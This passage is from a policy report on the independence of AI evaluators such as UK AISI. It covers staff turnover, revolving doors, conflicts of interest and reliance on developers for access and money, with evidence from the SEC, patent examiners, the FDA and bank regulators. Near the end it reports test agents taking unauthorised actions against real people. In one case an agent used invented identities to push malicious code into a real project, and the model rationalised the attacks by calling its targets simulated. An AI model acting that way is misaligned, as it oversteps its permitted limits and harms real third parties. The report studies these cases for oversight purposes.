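The result may not hold everywhere. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, a 2023 replication, reproduced the Brazilian findings but found no effect on test scores using the same method in Chile. A school is also easier to restaff than a frontier AI laboratory. Brazil has many qualified teachers, but an evaluator that loses its only specialist in, say, detecting deception by models may have nobody to take over the work.

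### Planning for people to leave

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the American military, expects its specialists to leave. Its roughly 100 programme managers usually serve three to five years. Many come from universities or companies and return there afterwards. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. A manager proposes a programme, chooses outside teams to do the research, and can stop funding those that fall behind.

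Fixed terms let DARPA hire people who would never accept a government career. They also bring in recent knowledge and give managers a reason to work quickly, because they know when they will leave. A failing programme is easier to end because the person who started it has often left.

According to Gailmard and Patty's model, it isn't worthwhile for people with little job security to become experts. DARPA largely avoids this problem by hiring people who are already experts and giving them wide discretion from the start. The outside market has rewarded these people for learning their skills, and most AI expertise also comes from that market.

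When a DARPA programme manager leaves, the agency loses some of what that person knew. A new manager may inherit a half-finished programme without believing in it, or fund an idea that failed ten years earlier if nobody remembers why it failed. The permanent staff who handle contracts, budgets and security stay on, and outside technical advisers often support one manager after another.

With shorter terms, an agency has to recruit more often and loses more of each specialist's time to learning the job. An institute with 100 technical staff would have to replace 25 people a year if all served four-year terms, and 50 if all served two-year terms. If a newcomer takes six months to become fully useful, that is an eighth of a four-year term but a quarter of a two-year one. A slow security clearance would shorten a specialist's useful time further.

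Evaluation also depends more on institutional memory than DARPA's work does. A research programme can end without a successor, but evaluators have to compare this year's model with last year's and know how the test changed in between. Without good records or someone who was there, a new team couldn't tell, for example, which of the two published figures for AISI's o1 hacking score to use as its baseline.

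An evaluator could still use fixed terms for part of its staff. Visiting researchers are well suited to inventing new attacks on safeguards, where recent experience matters a lot. Permanent staff would need to maintain the main tests, record every change to them, and keep the original transcripts in a form that others can use. They would also run the secure facilities and maintain working relationships with developers and intelligence agencies. Some of them need to be technical experts, because an administrator can't judge whether a new version of a test measures the same ability.

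### Retention at AISI and the US centre

AISI already employs some of its most important people on fixed terms. The two-year appointments it reported in 2025, including those of its heads of testing and alignment, should mostly end in 2027. To keep these people, AISI must put them through a merit-based selection process, but someone with a few months left and a job offer from a developer may not wait for the outcome.

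AISI has grown to more than 100 technical staff, which suggests that it can at least replace the people it loses, but headcount is weak evidence of retention. A team that grows from 80 to 100 in a year may have hired 20 people and lost none, or hired 60 and lost 40, and the second team would know much less about its own tests. To tell these cases apart, AISI would need to report how many technical staff leave each year, how long they had worked there, and whether they resigned or reached the end of a term.

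Money may make retention harder. AISI's flat budget will support fewer people as pay rises, and matching outside offers would reduce the number further.

In the United States, job security became a problem in 2025. New federal employees normally spend their first year, or two years in some posts, on probation, when an agency can dismiss them with few formalities. That February, the Trump administration told agencies to dismiss many of these employees. News outlets reported that NIST, the US centre's parent agency, was preparing to lose about 500 people. It dismissed far fewer in March, probably under 100. A federal court ordered several departments to take back dismissed staff, but an appeals court suspended the order in April.

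A total for NIST doesn't show how many of these people worked on AI testing. But the centre had started hiring only in 2024, so most of its staff were probably still on probation or had just finished it. They were at the stage when a specialist decides whether to learn a government job thoroughly or look for another. Even those who kept their jobs had seen how easily the government could dismiss them.

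ABC News reported in November 2026 that the US centre had "experienced departures", but gave no number. According to two former officials, staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office in the White House. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the testers' findings, which would reduce their influence. Others argue that a closer link to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which would give specialists a better reason to stay.

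The centre's decision to stop publishing probably hurts retention. Researchers who can't publish lose a way to influence developers and build a reputation, which they could have at AISI or METR. The centre also lacks a permanent director who could promise staff that things will change. It can afford only about 22 people, so five resignations would remove more than a fifth of the staff and could easily include everyone who knows how a particular test works.

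## Does the movement of staff between industry and government bias the work?

Movement of staff between industry and government can bias the work, but not always in industry's favour. American patent examiners approve more applications from the law firms that later hire them. But lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, won larger penalties if they later joined firms that specialise in defending companies against the SEC. Nobody has measured the effect on people who test AI models. A government evaluator can't avoid the problem by hiring only outsiders, because most people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer or could get a job at one.

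### Money and outlook

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions are steered towards the interests of the industry it oversees. In its material form, officials or their agency stand to gain something, such as well-paid future jobs, more valuable shares, or political support. This doesn't require a bribe, since an official who hopes to work for a company may avoid annoying it.

Cultural capture happens when officials come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable because they trained with its staff, respect the same people and hear its arguments every day. ProMarket gives the example of SEC lawyers, who spend much of their time dealing with lawyers for the companies they investigate. The company lawyers tend to be hostile to lawsuits by groups of investors. SEC lawyers seldom meet the lawyers who bring such suits, even when both are pursuing the same company, so they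 can come to share that hostility without anyone offering them a job.

People from industry may bring its outlook with them, and *The Foundations of Corporate Strategies* adds that they may feel they owe their old employer a favour. A tester from an AI developer might, for example, take it for granted that companies release models with known weaknesses in their safeguards. But some people leave companies because they disagree with them. A former employee who thinks a developer is reckless may test its models harder than an outsider would, which could also be a bias.

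Counting the people who have moved between industry and government can't prove capture by industry. *The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of the body that assesses whether drugs are good value for Britain's National Health Service, treats such moves as a warning sign about an institution, not as evidence that any particular person behaved badly.

### Going easy or showing off

One theory is that officials who expect to move to industry in a few years will be lenient towards companies that might offer them a job. A rival theory is that they will work harder, because companies pay for people who know the rules thoroughly, and winning a difficult case is a good way to show that knowledge. For example, a bank might want to hire a lawyer who often wins cases against banks.

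Both predictions can be true of the same official, who might be tough on most companies and gentle with one. Comparing officials who leave with those who stay can miss this, because if the leavers are more capable, they may look tougher on average even while favouring a future employer. A better test is whether an official treats the future employer differently from other companies.

The ideal data would come from an agency that assigns cases at random and records every decision, including decisions to do nothing. Researchers would also need to know where each official worked next and have an independent way to tell whether each decision was right. Only the patent study below comes close to meeting these conditions.

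### Lawyers and patent examiners

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had joined private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. Because 93% of cases settle, the researchers didn't measure toughness by wins. They looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

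Lawyers who left the SEC for private firms had collected more in cases that involved damages, but were otherwise no tougher or softer than their colleagues. The evidence of toughness was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC, even though these firms had the most to gain from lenient officials. Damages were 28% higher when the future employer ranked three-quarters of the way up for this kind of work than when it ranked in the middle. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely.

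Ability may explain part of this, although the researchers adjusted for law school and experience. They also found some signs of leniency. On a few measures, lawyers who later joined specialist firms got weaker results if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their next employer already had many former SEC staff.

deHaan and colleagues also looked at people moving the other way. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither consistently softer nor consistently tougher. This is some reassurance for an institute that recruits from industry, but the sample is small and the lawyers had worked for companies' law firms, not for the companies themselves.

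The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases where the SEC filed charges, so it misses the easiest favour, which is not filing them. *Revolving Regulators*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, says the SEC's own inspector general found cases where the revolving door appeared to help stave off enforcement, including ones involving the bank Bear Stearns and the Stanford Ponzi scheme. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this gap by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which lawyers could less easily drop. They found no extra leniency there, but that is only an indirect check.

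Patent examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality. The examiner sees the law firm's name on the cover sheet, and the firm sees the examiner's. A supervisor has to approve the decision but usually has little time to check it.

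Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points when the average grant rate was 63%. The lowest estimate controls for how often each examiner grants patents and how often each firm receives them, so lenient examiners and firms with good applications don't fully explain the result. Examiners who later joined law firms also had higher grant rates for all applicants, by about 4.5 percentage points.

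Tabakovic and Wollmann ran several tests that make it unlikely that examiners approved a firm's applications and later applied for a job there simply because they admired its work. They reasoned that people often choose jobs by location, and found that examiners granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postcode area as their eventual employer. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed at the patent office didn't.

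The favoured patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that some of the inventions shouldn't have been patented. An examiner who hoped to stay on good terms with local firms would produce the same figures without any explicit deal.

### Banks and medicines

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) draws on the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should leave for the private sector when and where their agency was strict. The paper measures strictness by the number of serious formal orders, such as those restricting a bank's growth. When there were more of these orders, slightly more people left for the private sector, and far more joined the regulators.

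This fits the idea that people go to a regulator to learn the rules and leave when their knowledge is most valuable. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports a similar pattern across industries, with companies appointing 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators after the rules that apply to them tighten substantially. But neither result shows how any individual official treated a future employer, and Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve". A bank needs more people who understand the rules after it receives a strict order, whether or not some examiners have been doing favours.

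Their explanation suggests a bias other than leniency. An official who will later sell their knowledge to companies has a reason to favour complicated rules, because companies will pay more for help with them. An AI tester could have a similar reason to prefer elaborate procedures that only a former insider knows how to satisfy.

Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, then doctors at Oregon Health and Science University, traced the later careers of 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2001 and 2010. According to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, 26 had left the agency, and 15 of them later worked or consulted for drug companies. Those 15 were 27% of all the reviewers and more than half of those who left.

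Those figures show that the move is common but not that it changed any decisions. The researchers couldn't compare approvals with refusals, because the FDA kept the refusal documents secret. Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, told KFF Health News that so many people check each decision that a single reviewer would struggle to act improperly without anyone noticing.

*The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023) examined decisions by 724 reviewers across 1,121 drug applications from 2009 to 2019. The 142 reviewers who later joined drug companies were no more likely than others to approve an application directly. But drugs approved by supervisors who later joined drug companies had more reports of harm after going on sale. Junior reviewers who later made the same move spent longer on their reviews than colleagues who didn't.

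Yang suggests that senior staff had the power to make a review less rigorous, whereas junior staff had little power to do favours but could take the time to show their skill. The public also benefited, as companies with more former FDA reviewers later produced drugs with fewer reports of harm. Such reports are a rough measure of a review's quality, because they also depend on how many people take a drug and how ill they are.

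### Why the results differ

Two features of the work could explain much of the disagreement: whether anyone else would notice a lenient decision, and how easily an official can favour a particular employer.

| Official | Who would notice a soft decision? | How easy is it to favour one employer? | Behaviour of those who later left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC trial lawyer | Judges, the press and other lawyers, once there is a case | Hard, because the penalty falls on the law firm's client | Tougher, if bound for specialist firms |
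| Patent examiner | Hardly anyone | Easy, because the firm's name is on each application | More lenient, especially to future employers |
| Bank regulator | The public sees formal orders but not routine ratings | Possible, but not measured | Unknown; more people left when orders were frequent |
| Senior drug reviewer | Colleagues | Fairly easy, because each application comes from one company | More lenient |
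| Junior drug reviewer | Supervisors | Hard, because others make the final decision | More thorough |

A law firm doesn't pay the penalty when the SEC wins a case against its client, and a tough SEC brings the firm more business. The firm therefore has little reason to resent the SEC lawyer who won if that lawyer later applies for a job there. A patent firm, by contrast, wants its clients' patents approved, and usually nobody argues the other side when an examiner approves a weak one.

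This explanation is plausible, but others could also fit results from four agencies. The SEC study might have found favouritism too if it had included the cases that lawyers never brought.

### What AI testers could hide

Testing an AI model is more like examining patents than suing companies. Each test concerns one developer's product, so a tester can easily favour a particular developer. Few people read the transcripts, and the US centre has stopped publishing its research. If a tester spends two days attacking a model's safeguards and finds nothing, the report could look much the same whether they tried hard or gave up early.

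But developers need people who can break their models, so testers have a strong career incentive to find serious weaknesses. The pressure to go easy on developers is probably greater in work that produces no impressive result, such as deciding whether to ask for more time, how worrying a transcript is, or how strongly to word a conclusion. Senior staff tend to make these decisions, and they were also the lenient ones in Yang's study. A second team that repeated some of the tests and reviewed the wording of reports would therefore be more useful than extra supervision of junior testers.

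The small number of employers makes the problem worse. A patent examiner who annoys one law firm can apply to hundreds of others, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a specialist who falls out with a few of them has few other places to work on those models. Nonprofits and universities offer other jobs, but usually with lower pay and less access to unreleased models.

Developers also pay their staff partly in shares. Suppose a researcher joins a government evaluator while still holding $2 million of shares in a developer. If a critical report took 1% off the company's value, the researcher would lose $20,000, or about a tenth of AISI's top salary. Keeping the researcher off evaluations of that company's models wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a bad result for a rival could raise the value of the researcher's shares.

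### Declaring interests and selling shares

Staff at both institutes must follow their governments' general rules on conflicts of interest. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of a company with which they are discussing a job. Holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares are exempt, but shares in a private company are not. AISI's staff are civil servants, who must tell their department about any shares whose value they could increase through their work. The department can then tell them what to do with the shares.

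Disclosure takes little effort and makes the other remedies possible, since a manager can't keep someone off a test without knowing about the conflict. It does less to stop bias directly. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins and earned more if the guesses were high. Advisers who had to reveal this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to correct for this.

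Confidential disclosure to an ethics office would put off few recruits, but publishing everyone's finances would put off more and give readers of a test report more detail than they need. Each report would only need to state whether anyone who worked on it had recently worked for the developer or held shares in the developer or a competitor.

Selling the shares removes the financial stake completely, so it is the best remedy for the researcher with $2 million in shares. It could also be the most expensive for the recruit. If the shares doubled after the sale, the researcher would have given up $2 million, which is more than ten years' pay at AISI's top salary. A private company may also restrict when employees can sell. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the investments, doesn't help much because the owner knows what went into it and the trustee may be unable to sell.

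Governments can reduce the cost to staff of selling their investments. American officials who have to sell an investment because of their job can apply to postpone the tax on their gains if they put the money into something neutral, such as a diversified fund. An evaluator could also give new staff until the company's next share sale to sell their shares, and keep them off all comparisons of frontier models in the meantime. An evaluator that demanded immediate sale would probably lose some of the people it most needs.

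### Keeping people off their old employer's models

Recusal means that someone with a conflict of interest takes no part in the decision. American officials should normally stay out of matters involving a company that employed them in the past year, unless an ethics official gives permission. They must also step aside during job negotiations, as Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains. The rule is a very small burden on recruits, but it can leave a small institute badly short of staff. If the US centre had five hacking specialists and two had just come from the same developer, only three could test that developer's models.

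Recusal is even harder for a director, who would miss many of the most important decisions if they couldn't discuss one of the leading developers. The centre faced this difficulty in April 2026, when the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it, but he was out within days.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. The department said only that it was going in a different direction. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that Burns was already director and was asked to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a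 year* also gives his ties to Anthropic as the reason and says he had been in the job for four days.

If his time at Anthropic was the reason, officials may have worried that he would favour the company. But the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. The defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials were concerned about bias or had a political objection to the company.

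Either way, the episode could discourage other applicants. Someone thinking of leaving a developer for the US centre would want to know whether their past rules them out. The department could settle this before making an offer by listing the work the candidate would have to avoid and naming the person who would do it instead. AISI also hires from developers and needs similar arrangements.

### Making leavers wait

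A cooling-off period bars certain jobs or contacts for a time after someone leaves government. American law mostly restricts contacts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*, the main rules cover attempts by former officials to influence the people they used to work with. So a former tester can usually join a developer straight away.

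The best evidence on these rules comes from *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), which used payroll data for the civilian federal workforce from 2004 to 2021. Senior officials can't contact their old agency on behalf of a new employer for one year after leaving, but only if their base pay has reached a certain threshold. In 35 agencies, an unusually large number of employees earned just below it. The researchers estimate that 31% of staff in these agencies deliberately stayed below the threshold, giving up an average of $11,000 in pay. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

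So even a mild restriction matters to officials who are thinking about their next job. It is less clear whether the restriction makes them stricter. The agencies with clustering imposed 51% fewer paperwork rules than others, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues take as a sign of leniency, but these agencies also differ in their powers and in the industries they oversee. The researchers estimate with a mathematical model that abolishing the ban would increase leniency by 1.3% and recruitment by only 0.1%. An earlier version of the work, summarised in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), estimated that doubling the restrictions would reduce leniency by 2% and recruitment by 0.14%.

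Those recruitment costs are too low to apply to AI. They are averages for a huge workforce, most of whom have many possible employers, and they concern a ban on contacts. A ban on working for any AI developer would rule out most of the best-paid jobs in the field. Tabakovic and Wollmann found clear favouritism but warn that their results don't by themselves justify such bans. People might not join the patent office if they couldn't use their experience afterwards, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

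The existing American ban would also not cover most of the people who test models. In 2025 the threshold was about $195,000 in base pay, excluding the supplement for expensive cities. Technical salaries in NIST's latest budget request are well below that. The ban would cover some senior researchers if the centre paid them above the ordinary scale, and they would have to weigh the extra salary against the ban.

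Even officials covered by the ban can advise a new employer in private. The BMJ's *Revolving door* reports that when a vaccine official named Fink left the FDA for the drug company Moderna, the agency's ethics staff told him the law didn't stop him from working "behind the scenes". Craig Holman of the campaign group Public Citizen called this a critical loophole. The FDA replied that such work isn't necessarily lobbying, according to BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door* (2024).

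Former staff who privately advise developers may do an AI evaluator more damage than those who lobby it. A former tester could tell a developer what the secret tests contain, and the company could train its next model to pass them. A ban on former staff contacting the institute wouldn't prevent this. Confidentiality rules help, as does AISI's practice of showing staff only what their role requires. The institute could also replace the most sensitive tasks when someone who knows them leaves.

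In Britain, a department can attach conditions to a former civil servant's next job or make the person wait before starting it. Below the most senior grades, officials have to apply for approval only if the move carries particular risks, for example because they dealt with the new employer or know its competitors' secrets. Almost any AISI tester who joined a developer would have to apply.

The most prominent British case in AI is Rishi Sunak's. As prime minister he launched the institute now called AISI, and in 2025 he became a paid, part-time adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted such jobs until the government closed it that October, found no sign that he had made any decision in office in the hope of getting the role. He had met Anthropic only in a group, and he said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had set up.

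ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) still imposed conditions. For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, approach it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government work. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics that didn't conflict with his time as prime minister. But he had left office 14 months earlier, so these conditions lasted only another ten months, until July 2026. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and as a member of Parliament he remains subject to a separate ban on paid lobbying.

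The conditions reduced the risk that Anthropic would gain special access through Sunak. They would do less to prevent bias in a tester who hopes for a job at Anthropic while examining its models, because the job would still be available. A waiting period would make the job less attractive, but an unpaid waiting period would be hard on someone who needs a salary.

Paying people while they wait would be fairer and would cost little. If 25 of AISI's technical staff left each year and all received six months' pay at a salary of £110,000, the cost would be about £1.4 million, or 2% of the institute's budget. Some recruits would still object to spending six months away from a field that changes this quickly. A sensible rule would require the wait only from people who had recently led tests of their new employer's models or knew its rivals' secrets.

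### Moving inspectors around

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They work at the plant every day, so they get to know its equipment and staff well. The commission has normally limited them to seven years at one site to keep them from becoming too close to the staff. Having to move can mean selling a house and finding new schools, which gives people a reason to turn down the job.

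Some experimental evidence supports rotating officials. In a 2004 laboratory game by Klaus Abbink, some players could bribe others who acted as officials. Bribes fell by almost half when players got new partners each round instead of keeping the same ones. But the pollution audits in Gujarat show that rotation isn't enough if other incentives stay the same, because false readings were common there even though auditors had to rotate.

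Rotation would be easier for an AI institute because a tester could switch from one developer's models to another's without moving house. It would weaken personal loyalties and let testers compare how different companies work. It wouldn't stop testers from wanting a job in the industry, and each switch would lose some knowledge of how a developer's models had changed. An institute could limit that loss by assigning two lead testers to each developer and moving only one at a time.

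## Can an evaluator stay independent when companies supply the access and the money?

A public body can take an industry's money and still make decisions the industry dislikes, as long as no single company can stop paying after a bad result. American drug regulation has worked roughly like this since 1992, although the industry got review deadlines in return, which may have made some decisions worse. Dependence on companies for access is harder to fix. A government can replace a lost grant with public money, but only Anthropic can supply an unreleased Anthropic model. In September 2026 AISI did not get one, and the White House was asking developers to hold back other models.

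### What drug companies buy with their fees

By the late 1980s the FDA had too few staff to review new drugs quickly, and patients and companies complained about the wait. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies. A company now pays a fee when it applies to sell a drug and a yearly fee for each product on the market. In fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, whether or not the FDA approved the drug, and the yearly fee was about $440,000. Industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs.

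In return, the FDA accepts targets of deciding on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of applications for drugs that promise a major advance within six. For entirely new drugs, these periods start after a 60-day initial check. A missed target doesn't mean automatic approval, and reviewers can meet a target by rejecting the drug.

The law expires every five years, and the current version runs until September 2027. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate the fees and targets with industry associations. They consult patient and consumer groups separately, publish the proposals for comment and send a package to Congress. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would have to lay off many reviewers. One drug company can't punish the FDA by withholding its fee, but the industry as a whole regularly bargains over how the agency works. The terms have also affected the FDA's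 priorities. For the first ten years, the agency could not spend the fees on monitoring the safety of drugs once they were on sale.

GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs the FDA approved under the new system and that later left the market for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years.

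Deadlines may still have made some decisions worse. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds, relative to other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
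| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs run into such problems. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, the central estimate would imply a withdrawal rate of about 10% for drugs approved just before a deadline, but the interval would run from under 3% to over a third.

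FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that the link with withdrawals was no longer statistically significant after they corrected them. Carpenter and colleagues accepted that some data needed correcting but maintained that the overall pattern held. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult applications take longer, so some of these drugs may have been riskier to begin with. The evidence is suggestive, concerns a minority of approvals, and is compatible with Philipson's estimate that the faster system did more good than harm overall.

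The FDA's fees paid for more reviewers and came with deadlines, but a government could charge AI developers fees to fund evaluators without accepting deadlines. Five companies had testing agreements with the US centre in May 2026. If they split the $84 million annual cost of IFP's fully equipped centre equally, each would pay about $17 million. A law could set the fee by a formula, such as a share of revenue. Developers would then not negotiate the fee with the people testing their models, though they would still lobby Congress about the formula.

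AI evaluators would face deadlines even if companies didn't pay them, because the developer chooses the release date. AISI and the US centre wanted more time with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and OpenAI wasn't paying either of them.

### Gifts to the institutes

AISI already accepts some company money for outside research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic was among the first backers, and Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. In February 2026 the British government announced that the fund had reached £27 million, with support from Microsoft and others, and that OpenAI was adding £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

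This money goes to outside researchers, so AISI's testers would keep their salaries if a company stopped giving. That makes it much less of a threat to independence than a fee for testing. But officials who have spent months persuading a company to contribute may be reluctant to publish a harsh report about it. Donors can also influence which problems a young field works on, especially if researchers expect to apply for the same money again.

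Free use of a developer's models for testing is a bigger concern. Thorough testing could use up the US centre's whole appropriation, so the centre would find free credits hard to turn down. But by deciding how many credits to give, a developer also controls how thoroughly testers can test its model, and therefore how capable the model looks.

An evaluator could accept computing credits from companies but keep enough public money to finish its most important tests without them. It could also state in each report who paid for the computing and whether having too little of it limited the results.

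### Banks that can choose their examiner

Developers can also influence evaluators by choosing which ones see their models. American banks have a similar choice, since they can operate under a state or national charter, and the charter determines who supervises them. State supervisors depend largely on fees from the banks they charter, so they lose income when a bank switches to a national charter.

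*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compares how state and federal examiners treated the same state-chartered banks. At many of these banks, the two kinds of examiner take turns on a fixed schedule, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The comparison is possible because the schedule, not the bank's condition, determines whose turn it is.

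Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, and state examiners partly undid this by raising ratings more often when their turn came. Banks reported more bad loans and kept more capital under federal examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government aid.

This is good evidence that two bodies can apply identical rules very differently, but weaker evidence that fear of losing banks made the states lenient. Agarwal and colleagues linked the gap mainly to state examiners giving more weight to the local economy, and partly to their having fewer resources. They found no support for explanations based on self-interest, including examiners' hopes of a job in banking.

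The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator of savings banks, is a clearer warning, though only a single case. It also relied on fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to its supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual, the biggest firm it oversaw, supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. A Senate investigation later concluded that the office's examiners had found hundreds of serious problems at Washington Mutual, but their superiors had not forced the bank to fix them. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office two years later.

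One advantage of the alternating examinations was that a lenient examiner's successor would soon examine the same bank. AISI and the US centre can check each other in the same way, but only if both get access to the model.

### What the access agreements promise

Most public information about the institutes' agreements comes from announcements. On 5 May 2026, NIST, the US centre's parent agency, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to its *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can evaluate models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, the kind of access AISI had asked for. Experts from other agencies may take part, and testing can happen on classified systems. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

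The US centre's older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also continue. A spokesperson told Axios that their terms have been updated (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). NIST said the renegotiation reflected directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan, so the government can use such agreements to change what its own testers work on.

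UK AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). AISI has credited Anthropic and OpenAI with providing internal tools and details of their safeguards. In December 2025 it signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which promised joint publications and access to its private models, data and ideas (Google DeepMind, 2025). One of the first subjects is monitoring the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

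| Term | US centre | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Time before release | No minimum announced | No minimum announced |
| Versions supplied | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | Has included internal tools and safeguard details |
| Publication | No right to publish announced | Joint publications on research with Google DeepMind |
| Exit | Voluntary | Voluntary |

"Before release" could mean two months or two days, though the separate classified process in the United States at least names a period of up to 30 days. Joint publication helps researchers share technical work, but it would suit a critical test report poorly because the company being criticised would be a co-author. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can leave without showing that the evaluator did anything wrong.

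Companies have not always provided the access they promised. In 2024 a parliamentary committee raised concerns about reports that AISI could not get some of the models that companies had agreed to share at the Bletchley summit, according to Computer Weekly.

### How a report could become softer

An evaluator can worry about losing access even if no developer has threatened to withdraw it. Suppose AISI thinks a blunt report would raise the chance of losing a developer's next model from 5% to 15%. If four developers supply nearly all the models worth testing, the added expected loss is a tenth of a quarter of AISI's pre-release work, or 2.5%. That loss is small, but the benefit of writing "serious" instead of "notable" in a single report may seem even smaller, and AISI faces the same choice with every report.

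The result could be a delayed publication, a finding that goes only to the company, or a decision not to ask for another week of testing. Outsiders would have trouble noticing any of these. They could compare AISI's wording with another evaluator's report on the same model, but the US centre no longer publishes its research.

Developers also have reasons to put up with criticism. AISI finds weaknesses they want to fix, and its testing can reassure customers and ministers only if people believe AISI would report a problem. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research earlier in 2026 and got much deeper access in October.

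The most relevant case at UK AISI began in July 2026, when agents in one of its hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI published an account within a week of discovering the problem. Agents took unauthorised action in ten of the test's 122 runs. eWeek counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst incident, an agent using Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project.

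Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model from AISI a month later. There is no direct evidence that this was retaliation, although it looks like it. The White House's wish to test models first is a better explanation, since it also covered OpenAI. The August account had embarrassed OpenAI too, though less than Anthropic, and OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release in early September.

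AISI didn't become noticeably gentler afterwards. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the government announced that access was back, the institute published a detailed study of what had gone wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often justified its attacks by reasoning, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problems were especially marked in Mythos 5.

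These publications are evidence against a general habit of softening findings, but they aren't typical. AISI's own systems had let the agents reach the internet, so the institute had to explain itself regardless of what Anthropic thought. Fear of losing access would more likely affect an ordinary report that nobody outside was waiting for.

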